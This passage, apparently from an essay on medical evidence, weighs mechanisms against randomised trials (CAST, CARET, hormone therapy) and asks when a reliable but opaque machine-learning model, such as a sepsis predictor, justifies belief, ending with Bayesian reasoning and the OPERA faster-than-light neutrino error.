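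He suggests resolving this by separating what it takes to establish a cause from what follows once it is established. Evidence that makes a mechanism plausible may be enough to establish that smoking causes cancer. Once researchers establish this, they have also established that a mechanism exists, because the causal claim implies one. Similarly, a person who learns from a limited sample that all emeralds are green now knows something about emeralds she has never seen, although her sample did not guarantee it.

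Wilde admits that this can look like getting evidence from nowhere, but established scientific theories often go beyond the evidence that led people to accept them. Even on this account, a doctor with a patient to treat needs to check only that a mechanism is plausible, and she can leave it to others to confirm it.

### Trials as evidence of a mechanism

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence by how researchers obtained it, puts randomised trials near the top and puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom or leaves it out. Howick thinks good trials can establish a cause on their own. His examples include aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes implanted in the brain suppress the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease. When he wrote in 2011, researchers did not know with any certainty how the stimulation works.

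Williamson doubts that trials alone established these treatments. Doctors knew that aspirin and anaesthetics worked, for instance, before anyone tested them in systematic trials. But he accepts that trials alone can sometimes be enough, and argues by elimination that this is compatible with his thesis. Suppose that enough good, independent studies agree and find a large effect. Suppose also that researchers have ruled out fishing, time trends and the other non-causal explanations, and that nothing else they know is evidence against a mechanism. Then the treatment must affect the outcome or the outcome must affect the treatment, and either way some mechanism connects them. If the treatment came first, it is the cause.

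The trials have then provided evidence that a mechanism exists without showing how it works. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, distinguishes mechanistic evidence as a type of evidence from mechanisms as the thing the evidence is about. Laboratory work on cells is a different type of evidence from a trial, but both can bear on whether a mechanism exists. Illari thinks two weaker versions of the thesis are worth keeping and the stronger ones are not.

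Howick suspects that the reply is circular. If we infer a mechanism from a trial only because the trial shows an effect and every effect must have a mechanism, then the trial had already established the effect. He seems right about such cases. Once the trials are good enough, inferring a mechanism from them gives a doctor no further reason to use or refuse the treatment.

Trials are rarely that good. Williamson finds hardly any such cases in IARC's reviews, except possibly cancers caused by mists from strong acids. Where human studies are fewer or weaker, other evidence about mechanisms can settle the question. In 2002 the agency reviewed aristolochic acid, which some Chinese herbs contain. Studies linked the herbs to cancer, but the human evidence about the acid itself was limited. That evidence was still limited when the agency reviewed the acid again some years later, but the evidence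 about the mechanism had become strong, so the agency could treat the acid as an established cause of cancer.

Knowing a mechanism can also make a trial unnecessary. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, came into use for newborns whose immature lungs could not supply enough. Observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood well how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the evidence was already sufficient before the trials. If he is right, insisting on trials led to avoidable deaths, as insisting on a mechanism did in Vienna.

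Howick agrees that reasoning from mechanisms is sometimes enough. Large goitres, which are swellings of the thyroid, can press on the windpipe. Clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks them without serious side effects, so it was safe to infer that it would also make breathing easier, which is a short and well-understood step. This shouldn't have needed a trial, but researchers ran one, and patients did breathe better.

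### Acting before anyone has established the cause

Even a researcher who fully accepts the thesis may act without knowing the mechanism. Williamson distinguishes establishing a cause from acting on it as a precaution. If a treatment has little downside, or if failing to treat would do serious harm, it may be right to go ahead before anyone has established that the treatment works. The thesis therefore sets a standard for what researchers may build on in later work, but doesn't settle whether a doctor should use a treatment now.

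Defenders of the thesis could describe the 1962 proposals against smoking as precautions of this kind, but Wilde doubts this defense. Misplaced measures cost individuals and governments money and can make people less willing to believe later health advice. He thinks these harms arguably outweigh the benefits of acting as a precaution, so the proposals would have been inappropriate unless the College had established the cause.

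Whether this is right depends on how large the costs are. Suppose a campaign would cost £1 million, including the loss of trust if it proves mistaken, and would bring benefits worth £20 million if smoking causes lung cancer. The campaign is worth running if the chance that smoking is the cause is above 5%, which is far less than it would take to establish that smoking is the cause. A ban with the same benefits that costs £15 million is worth imposing only if that chance is above 75%.

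Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had studied smoking and lung cancer with Doll, took a similar view of evidence in *The environment and disease* (1965). He wrote that for preventive medicine "the decisive question" is whether changing some feature of the environment will change how often an illness occurs. Finding out how it does so may take a great deal of research, and he did not think people always had to wait for the results before acting. He welcomed a plausible biological explanation but did not think anyone could demand one, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time.

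He thought the strength of evidence needed depended on the action. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm. (Thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women had taken for sickness, had recently caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.) Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they like.

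That last example gives Wilde some support, because Hill counted interference with people's habits as a serious drawback. But Hill's scale depends on the harm done if the causal claim is false. Either a known mechanism or a better study can make the claim more credible.

### Treatments with a good explanation that failed

London has a broader objection to putting explanation first. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the causes involved fairly completely, but doctors seldom have such complete knowledge. Theories about disease and how drugs act have guided much of drug development, yet about nine out of ten drugs that enter it never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials that usually come last, fail there.

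London concludes that results from rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories that are supposed to explain them. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example. Doctors regarded frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack as a warning of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed these beats seemed likely to save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped after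 an average follow-up of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. It adds that the researchers later tested a third drug against a placebo and stopped that trial too, in 1992, because more patients were dying on the drug. Howick repeats an estimate from a 2006 book that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

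The doctors' mistake resembles that of the hotel manager who raises his prices to fill his rooms. Extra heartbeats may be a sign of danger, but getting rid of them doesn't necessarily remove the danger. The doctors knew what the drugs did to the heartbeat, but nobody had tested whether patients who took them lived longer. This partial explanation made the treatment look better supported than it was.

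The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) overturned a different kind of evidence. Beta-carotene is a plant pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* describes nine major studies that compared people with and without lung cancer. All nine found a lower risk among those who ate more pigments of this family. Seven other studies found less lung cancer among people with more beta-carotene in their blood, after allowing for smoking.

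*Nested case–control study of telomere length and lung cancer risk*, a later paper that used blood samples from the CARET trial, reports that researchers randomly assigned 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer to take either beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The researchers stopped the treatment after an average of four years because more people in the treated group were getting lung cancer and dying. *Vitamin A and Retinoid Derivatives for Lung Cancer* reports increases of 28% in lung cancer, 46% in deaths from lung cancer and 18% in deaths from any cause.

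CARET gives at least as much reason to distrust correlations as to distrust theories. Most earlier studies of blood levels had found a stronger link with fruit and vegetables than with the pigments. Something else in the food, or in the lives of people who eat it, may have protected them.

Having both kinds of support does not guarantee success either. Howick describes the case of hormone replacement therapy, which many women take after the menopause. One study compared 2,656 women who took it with 3,437 who did not and found fewer deaths among those who did, from every cause except cancer. Other studies found much the same. There was also a mechanism, because oestrogen appeared to lower the level of fats in the blood, widen the blood vessels and make clots less likely. Then in 2002 a randomised trial suggested that the therapy made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. (Some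 researchers think that it still protects women in their fifties, since most of those in the trial were older.)

The earlier studies had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be victims of homicide. Hormone tablets could not plausibly prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Someone could notice this without knowing anything about oestrogen.

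In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez and her colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading medical journals and counted 396 medical reversals, in which a trial found that an established practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative. The count shows that trials often overturn accepted practice, but not whether practices with a good theory behind them do worse than those without one.

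Many of these failures don't count against Williamson's thesis, because it requires a correlation as well as a mechanism. He never proposed that doctors should act on a theory alone. London's examples show that an explanation is a poor substitute for a trial, but not that it would be harmful to require an explanation as well as a trial. The case against also requiring an explanation rests on the delay this causes, as with childbed fever.

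### Genetic evidence and drug approval

There is also evidence that causal knowledge helps people choose what to test. Eric Minikel and his colleagues reported in 2024 that drug programmes with genetic support were about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as programmes without it. A programme has genetic support if variants in the gene for the drug's target, usually a protein, are linked to the disease the drug is meant to treat. People inherit such variants largely at random, so comparing people with and without them is a little like running an experiment on the target.

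Most programmes with genetic support still fail. For example, if 8% of programmes without it succeeded, a ratio of 2.6 would mean about 21% of those with it succeeded. The two sets of programmes may also differ in other ways, since companies choose which ones to pursue.

The finding suggests that drug developers do better by considering causes than by testing whatever comes to hand. But the genetic evidence mainly establishes a causal effect: changing the target changes the disease. The steps in between may remain unknown. The finding helps developers decide which drugs to put into trials, so it gives doctors no reason to withhold a drug that has already done well in good trials.

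Drug regulators have taken a similar position. American law requires a company to show that its drug is safe and, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that it is effective, but not to know how it works. The label must summarise what is known about the mechanism or say that it is unknown. In 2012 Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and her colleagues estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism, so lithium belongs to a sizeable minority.

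## Whether reliability alone justifies trusting an opaque source

Doctors can cite clinical trials to justify prescribing lithium, but they can cite only a model's track record to justify acting on an opaque sepsis model's warning. Philosophers debated whether reliability is enough to justify a belief long before hospitals used machine-learning models.

### Reliable processes and accessible reasons

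In 1979 Alvin Goldman set out the best-known form of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he counts a process as reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Sight, memory and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified only if those are justified too.

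Goldman's process reliabilism does not require people to know that the process that produces their belief is reliable. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, although she knows nothing about eyes and has never tested her own.

The rival view, whose main form is evidentialism, is that a person needs reasons she can find by reflecting. According to Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, evidentialists consider a belief justified if the believer's total evidence supports it, and most of them count only experiences and similar mental states as basic evidence.

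Reliabilism explains why people should want justified beliefs, since beliefs from reliable processes tend to be true. On many evidentialist views, a person's beliefs could be justified even if nearly all of them were false. But reliabilism also makes justification partly a matter of luck. If a software fault ruins the sepsis model overnight, a doctor who has no sign of the fault and believes its warning in the morning has the same reasons as she did the day before. Yet a reliabilist has to say that she was justified then and isn't now. Some philosophers reply that such a person is blameless, though not justified. Beddor compares her to a driver who breaks the speed limit because his speedometer has just failed. This seems to describe the doctor fairly. The hospital has no reason to blame her, but it should stop using the model.

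### Chicken-sexers, Norman and Truetemp

Chicken-sexers sort day-old chicks, which look almost alike, into males and females. In the version philosophers tell, they are nearly always right but cannot say how. (Real chicken-sexing is less mysterious. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported in 1987 that brief instructions about which shapes to look for brought novices close to professional level on photographs of chicks.) A reliabilist says the sexer's belief about a chick is justified. Someone who insists on accessible reasons has to deny this, unless the sexer has a reason other than the look of the chick.

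The sexers make reliabilism look sensible, but an example Laurence BonJour gave in 1980 counts against it. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anybody could have it. One day he comes to believe that the president is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. Keith Lehrer later described a Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know why he has these beliefs and has never checked them.

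Goldman, a reliabilist, later suggested that people judge beliefs using mental lists of good and bad processes, and that clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. This may explain why people judge Norman as they do, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Another reliabilist, Jack Lyons, holds that a belief that isn't inferred is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints. That would exclude Truetemp's implant but not the doctor's belief, which she infers from a warning on a screen. But by Goldman's rule for inferred beliefs, she then needs to be justified in believing that the warnings are usually right.

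Each of these people could acquire a checked record of success. Norman could write down where he thinks the president is before he sees the news, and be right 95 times out of 100. Truetemp could compare his beliefs with a thermometer, and the sexer's employer could raise the chicks and count the hens. Each would then have an argument from past success, without having learned how the ability works, and an evidentialist could accept that argument as readily as a reliabilist. Norman's original problem was therefore a lack of evidence that he was reliable, which he could get without an explanation of clairvoyance.

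An explanation might still help the clairvoyant, because clairvoyance is so improbable that a friend might suspect somebody of feeding him information. Knowing how he did it would settle the matter, but stricter tests could also rule out a trick.

The record must also come from checks that could have shown the source to be wrong. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. She eventually decides that the gauge is reliable, but she could never have found it wrong, because she relied on it alone to tell her how full the tank was. A hospital could make a similar mistake if its doctors diagnosed sepsis partly because the model had warned of it, and the hospital then used those diagnoses to check the model. Tests of the babies' blood by laboratory staff who hadn't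 seen the warnings would provide a better check.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They say that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. But they add a requirement that Goldman rejected. A researcher who thinks a way of checking simulations is reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Without this requirement, they argue, the theory could not explain the effort scientists put into their checks.

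Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody can trust the results. Trusting the simulation therefore requires trusting other processes, which in turn depend on others. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

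The added requirement brings them close to the rival view. Their researcher is like Norman with his notebook. She doesn't need to follow the steps inside the simulation, but she does need reasons for trusting it from outside. They find such reasons in four places:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
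- robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models give the same result;
- the past successes and failures of the methods used;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Robustness analysis needs some care, since two models that share a false assumption may agree because of it.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to learned models and contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an output. On the transparency view, a person is justified if somebody has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output and she has reasons to believe it did arrive that way. On computational reliabilism, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators".

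A simple counterexample defeats the first definition. A program that diagnoses flu in everyone with a headache is perfectly transparent, but seeing how it works gives nobody a reason to believe it. People who ask for transparency usually want to inspect a program's steps to judge whether they are good. The second definition combines being carefully built with being right most of the time, but a program can have either property without the other.

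Durán divides the indicators into three types.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | An example from Durán |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, validation, sound coding, handling of errors | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, failed here: its poorly tested software gave patients overdoses |
| Scientific practice | Whether the field's concepts, theories and experts helped to shape the algorithm | BenevolentAI's drug-search system contains known relations between genes, diseases and drugs |
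| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and replication by the wider community | Scientists disputed the dangers of a drug that BenevolentAI's system had proposed |

That drug was baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used the system to look for existing drugs that might help patients. Its graph of biological relations suggested that baricitinib would make it harder for the virus to enter cells and would also reduce the signals that drive inflammation.

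This is a proposed mechanism, so the second type of indicator does involve explanation. Durán does not require an explanation of why the algorithm gives its output, but he gives more credit to an algorithm that contains accepted theories about the world. He calls an algorithm without such theories "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks it unlikely to deserve scientific standing, however well it predicts.

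He does allow an exception. He imagines a version of the system that picks out baricitinib from patterns in data alone. Researchers could not believe this result at face value, but they could come to be justified once the scientific community had assessed it and clinical trials had shown that the drug was worth using. A theory inside the algorithm is then only one way of earning trust. (Durán is not consistent about this, since he also calls the second type of indicator necessary.)

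The baricitinib case supports the exception. The drug's mechanism gave reasons both for and against using it, because critics pointed out that blocking the same signals could weaken the body's defences against viruses. RECOVERY, a large British trial that reported in 2022, found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13%. Researchers used the proposed mechanism to help choose a drug to test, but they could not determine from it whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

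### The classifier that claimed to recognise criminals

Durán's main test case is a model that he thinks nobody should believe. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of classifier on photographs of 1,856 people and claimed that all four could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They said they had controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression. According to Durán, about 1,120 of the people had no convictions, and the rest were convicts or wanted suspects.

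The best of the four was a convolutional neural network, a kind of learned model often used for images. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) quotes its reported accuracy as 89.51%. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal, was 0.954, which Durán mistakenly takes to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. A program that labelled everyone a non-criminal would have been right about 60% of the time.

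Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Its accuracy dropped to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the real labels were correlated with something visible in the photographs, but it doesn't show what that was.

In *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for their 2017 university course Calling Bullshit, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West asked where Wu and Zhang's photographs came from. The criminals' pictures were official identity photographs, while the others came from the web, where people tend to post flattering pictures of themselves. In the examples Wu and Zhang printed, the non-criminals seem to be smiling faintly and the criminals do not. One of the features that separated the groups was the curve of the upper lip, which changes when a person smiles. Bergstrom and West thought the network had probably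 learned to detect smiles. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* argues that this whole line of research has the same kind of flaw, in that something irrelevant about the photographs was correlated with the labels.

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang complain that some critics misrepresented their motive and objective, and say they meant the work only for academic discussion. Durán reports that they also changed the network's design and retrained it, and that its accuracy stayed high. That doesn't answer the objection, since a different network can learn to detect smiles from the same photographs.

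The accuracy figure could not reveal the error because the test photographs had the same fault as the training photographs. A test in which one photographer took all the pictures under the same instructions might have revealed it, because the network would probably have done much worse.

Durán thinks transparency would not have helped either. Wu and Zhang could point to the parts of the network that produced an output, but could not use those parts to justify believing that output. He concedes in a footnote that an explanation of the model might have shown that it ignored everything relevant to crime. The critics did get some help of this kind, because Wu and Zhang had published measurements of the features that distinguished the two groups.

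Durán himself relies on background knowledge. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contained no theory about either. He concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of his face, however accurate the network was. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that reliability justifies belief. If the network had been right about most new people, Durán would have to explain why the missing theory still mattered. A simpler objection is that nobody had shown the network to be reliable outside one set of photographs.

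Background theory can also mislead. In the nineteenth century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso taught that born criminals have recognisable faces, and his followers would have welcomed Wu and Zhang's result. Knowing how the photographs had been collected did the most to expose the error in that result, and this requires no theory of crime or access to the inside of the network.

### Reliable over which cases?

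Suppose a face classifier correctly identified 90% of criminals and 90% of other people, and the police used it on 10,000 men, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 90 criminals and 990 innocent men. It would be right about 90% of the men overall, but only one in twelve of those it flagged would be a criminal, so its reliability depends on whether one counts all its outputs or only the flags.

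Philosophers call a broader version of this difficulty the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, sight, or sight of a maple tree in good light. These may differ in reliability, and reliabilism does not seem to determine which one matters. Some reliabilists use psychology or everyday descriptions to choose. Others reply that evidentialists have a similar problem, because they must say what evidence a belief is based on.

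With a learned model, the process is fairly easy to describe as believing the model's output. It is harder to decide which inputs to count when judging its reliability. Nearly every image classifier is unreliable if one counts all possible images, most of which are meaningless static. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and his colleagues reported that a classifier misidentified vehicles in 97% of the possible poses, for instance by taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. But if one counts only the present case, any process that gives a correct answer is perfectly reliable. Adding two and two gives the same answer as multiplying them, for example, but addition is not a reliable way to multiply.

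A reliabilist can narrow the range of cases used to judge a model's reliability. She can count only cases in which the model gives, or should have given, the same kind of output as now, and among those, only cases whose inputs plausibly resemble the present one. The range must stay fairly wide, and nobody may choose it because the model does well there. The model's success in that range must also not be accidental. It could, for example, result from training on many such cases.

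A program may be reliable enough to justify believing its judgments about some people but not others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that judged a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men, but one was only 65.3% accurate for dark-skinned women.

Suppose a sepsis model is right about 950 of 1,000 babies. It is right about 882 (98%) of the 900 born near term, but only 68 of the 100 born very early. A doctor treating a very premature baby should judge the model's prediction by its 68% accuracy for these babies rather than its overall 95%.

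Trusting a model in a new case because it was reliable in past ones requires knowing which similarities between the cases matter. A doctor would group babies by age and weight, but a model's predictions might also depend on the make of the monitor, which no doctor would consider a difference between patients. Testing can reveal this without an explanation of the model, but only if someone thinks to compare its accuracy across monitors.

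### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) accepts that a reliable model can give people justified beliefs. He thinks they should trust it only if they meet the stricter standard of being in a position to know that its outputs are correct. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified and true belief about the time, but doesn't know what time it is.

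Vandenburgh's main example is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients with and without the disease came from different collections, which differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use this difference. Vandenburgh asks readers to suppose that such a model is reliable anyway. Its correct answers would still depend partly on how patients happened to be standing.

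He calls the missing condition safety. A belief is safe if it would also be true in all similar situations where the person would form it. Her belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe because a minute later she would still believe it was 8:14. A Covid diagnosis is unsafe if the model would have given the same answer for a healthy patient standing in the same position.

Safety does not forbid every use of an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. The model calculates

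z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0. If x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The model uses y in its calculation but is always right. An explanation that mentioned y might worry a user for no good reason.

Safety also depends on where people use the model. A model that mistakes SARS for Covid does no harm where nobody has SARS. Vandenburgh argues that where SARS is common, even the model's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Similarly, the possibility of image tampering matters only where tampering is reasonably likely.

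Reliabilists can accept much of this. If they measure reliability over similar cases, they will include patients who stand differently, and a model that depends on posture will do badly. The remaining disagreement is about mistakes among similar cases, since reliability allows some and safety allows none.

Vandenburgh defends the stricter standard with a court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the buses in the city. Most people think this isn't enough to hold the company liable, and a common explanation is that people should act only on what they know. But that can't be a general rule, since it would stop doctors from giving a baby antibiotics as a precaution. Vandenburgh's standard is better suited to decisions that blame or punish someone. He adds that people can reasonably object to decisions based on the wrong features,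 no matter how often those decisions are correct.

### When the expert and the system disagree

Suppose a doctor examines a patient and recommends one treatment, but an opaque system recommends another. She cannot question the system as she could a colleague. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem. Computational reliabilism seems to offer a simple solution, which is to follow whichever is more reliable.

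Hatherley replies that people often cannot tell whether the system or the doctor is more reliable. The system may do better across the whole population, the doctor in the local community, and the system again among patients with a particular disease. He sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons to the others. He also says that claims that systems outperform experts have usually proved exaggerated or misleading on closer scrutiny.

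The answer to the generality problem helps here, because it favours the comparison among patients like this one. But even that comparison may be the wrong one to use, since the doctor needs to know who is usually right when they disagree. Suppose they each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients:

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 800 |
| Only the system right | 100 |
| Only the doctor right | 50 |
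| Both wrong | 50 |

The system is right 900 times and the doctor 850 times. When they disagree, the system is right two times out of three, so always following it is better than never following it. Now suppose that 30 of the 150 disagreements concern patients with a rare condition, and that the doctor is right in 25 of these. If she trusts herself about those patients and the system about everyone else, 920 diagnoses will be correct. She can learn when to trust herself from a record of past disagreements, without finding out why the system gives its answers.

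Hospitals may not have such records, and a rare kind of patient may provide too few disagreements to learn from. In those cases, Hatherley is right that reliability does not settle the matter. The doctor may also have information that the system lacks, such as what the mother said about the baby's feeding. Reliabilists accept that new evidence can undermine a belief produced by a reliable process. For example, a woman who sees a red vase should become less confident that it is red if a friend tells her it is a white vase under a red lamp. Similarly, a disagreement with the system gives the doctor a reason to look again, whichever of the two is more reliable on average.

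The problem gets harder when developers retrain a system to keep up with changes in patients and equipment, because the new version may give a different diagnosis from the same data. The doctor then has to reconcile the new diagnosis with the earlier version's as well as with her own. She can ask human experts why they changed their minds, but she can't see why the system's answer changed, an inability Hatherley calls "update opacity".

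An update that improves average accuracy can still make a system harder to use well. Suppose the old version was right about 900 patients out of 1,000, and the new one is right about 930 but wrong about 40 of the patients the old one got right. The doctor may have learned from experience to trust the system about patients like those 40. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 860 out of 900, or about 96%. Developers can calculate it by running both versions on the same cases, but the doctor can't learn from the score alone which patients the new version gets wrong.

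## Surprising experimental findings and surprising outputs of learned models

A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from an opaque system has to decide how strongly to believe it. Scientists face a similar decision when an experiment produces a result nobody can explain, and they usually want more evidence for it than for one they expected. They can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out when this is reasonable and how much more evidence they need.

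### How much a mechanism is worth

The rule is simplest with odds. (Odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a probability of 1%.)

odds after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if the finding is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the drug works (a power of 0.8) and 5% of the time if it does nothing. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The table gives the probability that the drug works after one or more positive trials, for two starting probabilities.

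| Independent positive trials | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 14% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 98% |

Of 1,000 drugs that each have a 1% chance of working, about ten work, and eight of those get a positive result. About 50 of the 990 that don't work also get a positive result by chance. So only eight of the 58 positive results, or about 14%, are right.

A plausible mechanism changes the starting point. Suppose a drug has a 99% chance of working if a proposed mechanism is real and a 1% chance if it isn't, and biologists think the mechanism is as likely to be real as not. The prior probability that the drug works, meaning its probability before any trial, is then

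0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

One positive trial now raises the biologists' confidence to 94%. Without the mechanism, they would have started at 1% and needed three positive trials to reach at least 94%. Moving from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, and two positive trials multiply them by 256, so in this example knowing the mechanism provides a little less evidence than two positive trials.

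It is worth that much only if the biologists are right about their theory. If the mechanism actually had a one in 20 chance of being real, the prior would be about 6% and one positive trial would raise it to 50%, so biologists who were confident in the mechanism would find that trial far more convincing than they should.

Replication can therefore replace a mechanism, but each new trial multiplies the odds by 16 only if its errors are independent of those in the other trials. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a laboratory's equipment has a lasting fault that produces a positive result every time. An unbroken run of positives, however long, then has a probability of at least 1% if the finding is false and at most 100% if it is true, so all the repeats together can multiply the odds by no more than 100. A finding that started with a 1% chance of being true can never get above about 50%, because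 the fault explains the results equally well and was about as likely to begin with.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the physicists of the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light, which no accepted theory allowed. Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that hardly ever interact with matter. The CERN laboratory near Geneva sent them through about 730 km of rock to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. The gap was about six times the estimated error, so chance was a very poor explanation.

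Faster-than-light neutrinos had a tiny prior probability. Relativity had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than CERN's, so they did not strictly rule out OPERA's result. Suppose a physicist gave faster-than-light neutrinos one chance in a million and an unknown lasting fault one chance in a hundred. By the reasoning above, no number of early neutrinos from the same equipment should have raised the first probability above about one in 10,000.

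The physicists had measured both distance and time carefully. In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (2011), Adam, Agafonova and colleagues report that surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. The Swiss national institute for measurement calibrated the satellite link between the clocks at the two ends, and its German counterpart checked the calibration separately.

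Some critics suspected the statistics. CERN had been sending protons, which produce the neutrinos, in pulses of 10.5 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as the neutrinos' apparent lead over light. Nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino, so the team compared the overall timing of more than 15,000 neutrinos with that of the protons. Late in 2011 CERN sent short, widely spaced bunches instead, which allowed the team to match each neutrino to its bunch. The neutrinos still appeared to arrive early. This ruled out the statistical method as the cause, but it did not make faster-than-light travel much more likely, because the test used the same clock. Giorgio Giacomelli, a member of the team, notes the shared clock in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013).

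The timing error came from a badly connected optical fibre, 8.3 km long, that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock underground. In December 2011, the team found that the delay in this fibre was 73 nanoseconds longer than when they had measured it in 2006 and 2007. The bad connection reduced the light reaching the circuit that turned the signal into an electric pulse, so the circuit took longer to respond. The underground clock therefore ran late and recorded too early an arrival time for each neutrino. Reconnecting the cable properly returned the delay to its earlier value, and connecting it badly on purpose brought the extra delay back.

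Correcting this error delayed the neutrinos' measured arrival by 73 nanoseconds, which turned an early arrival of 60 nanoseconds into a late one, as if they were heavy particles. Giacomelli describes a chaotic meeting in Bologna at which a young colleague said he hoped there wasn't a second error. There was a second error, in the master clock. Its oscillator ran fast by about one part in eight million, which made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds later than they were. After correcting both errors, Adam and colleagues found an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the margin of error.

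The team also worked out when the problem began, using a check that did not depend on CERN or its neutrinos. Cosmic rays produce particles called muons, and about two a week flew almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. After some months, the team had enough records to see that the measured time between the two detectors had shifted in August 2008, stayed shifted until the end of 2011 and returned to normal once the cable was back in place.

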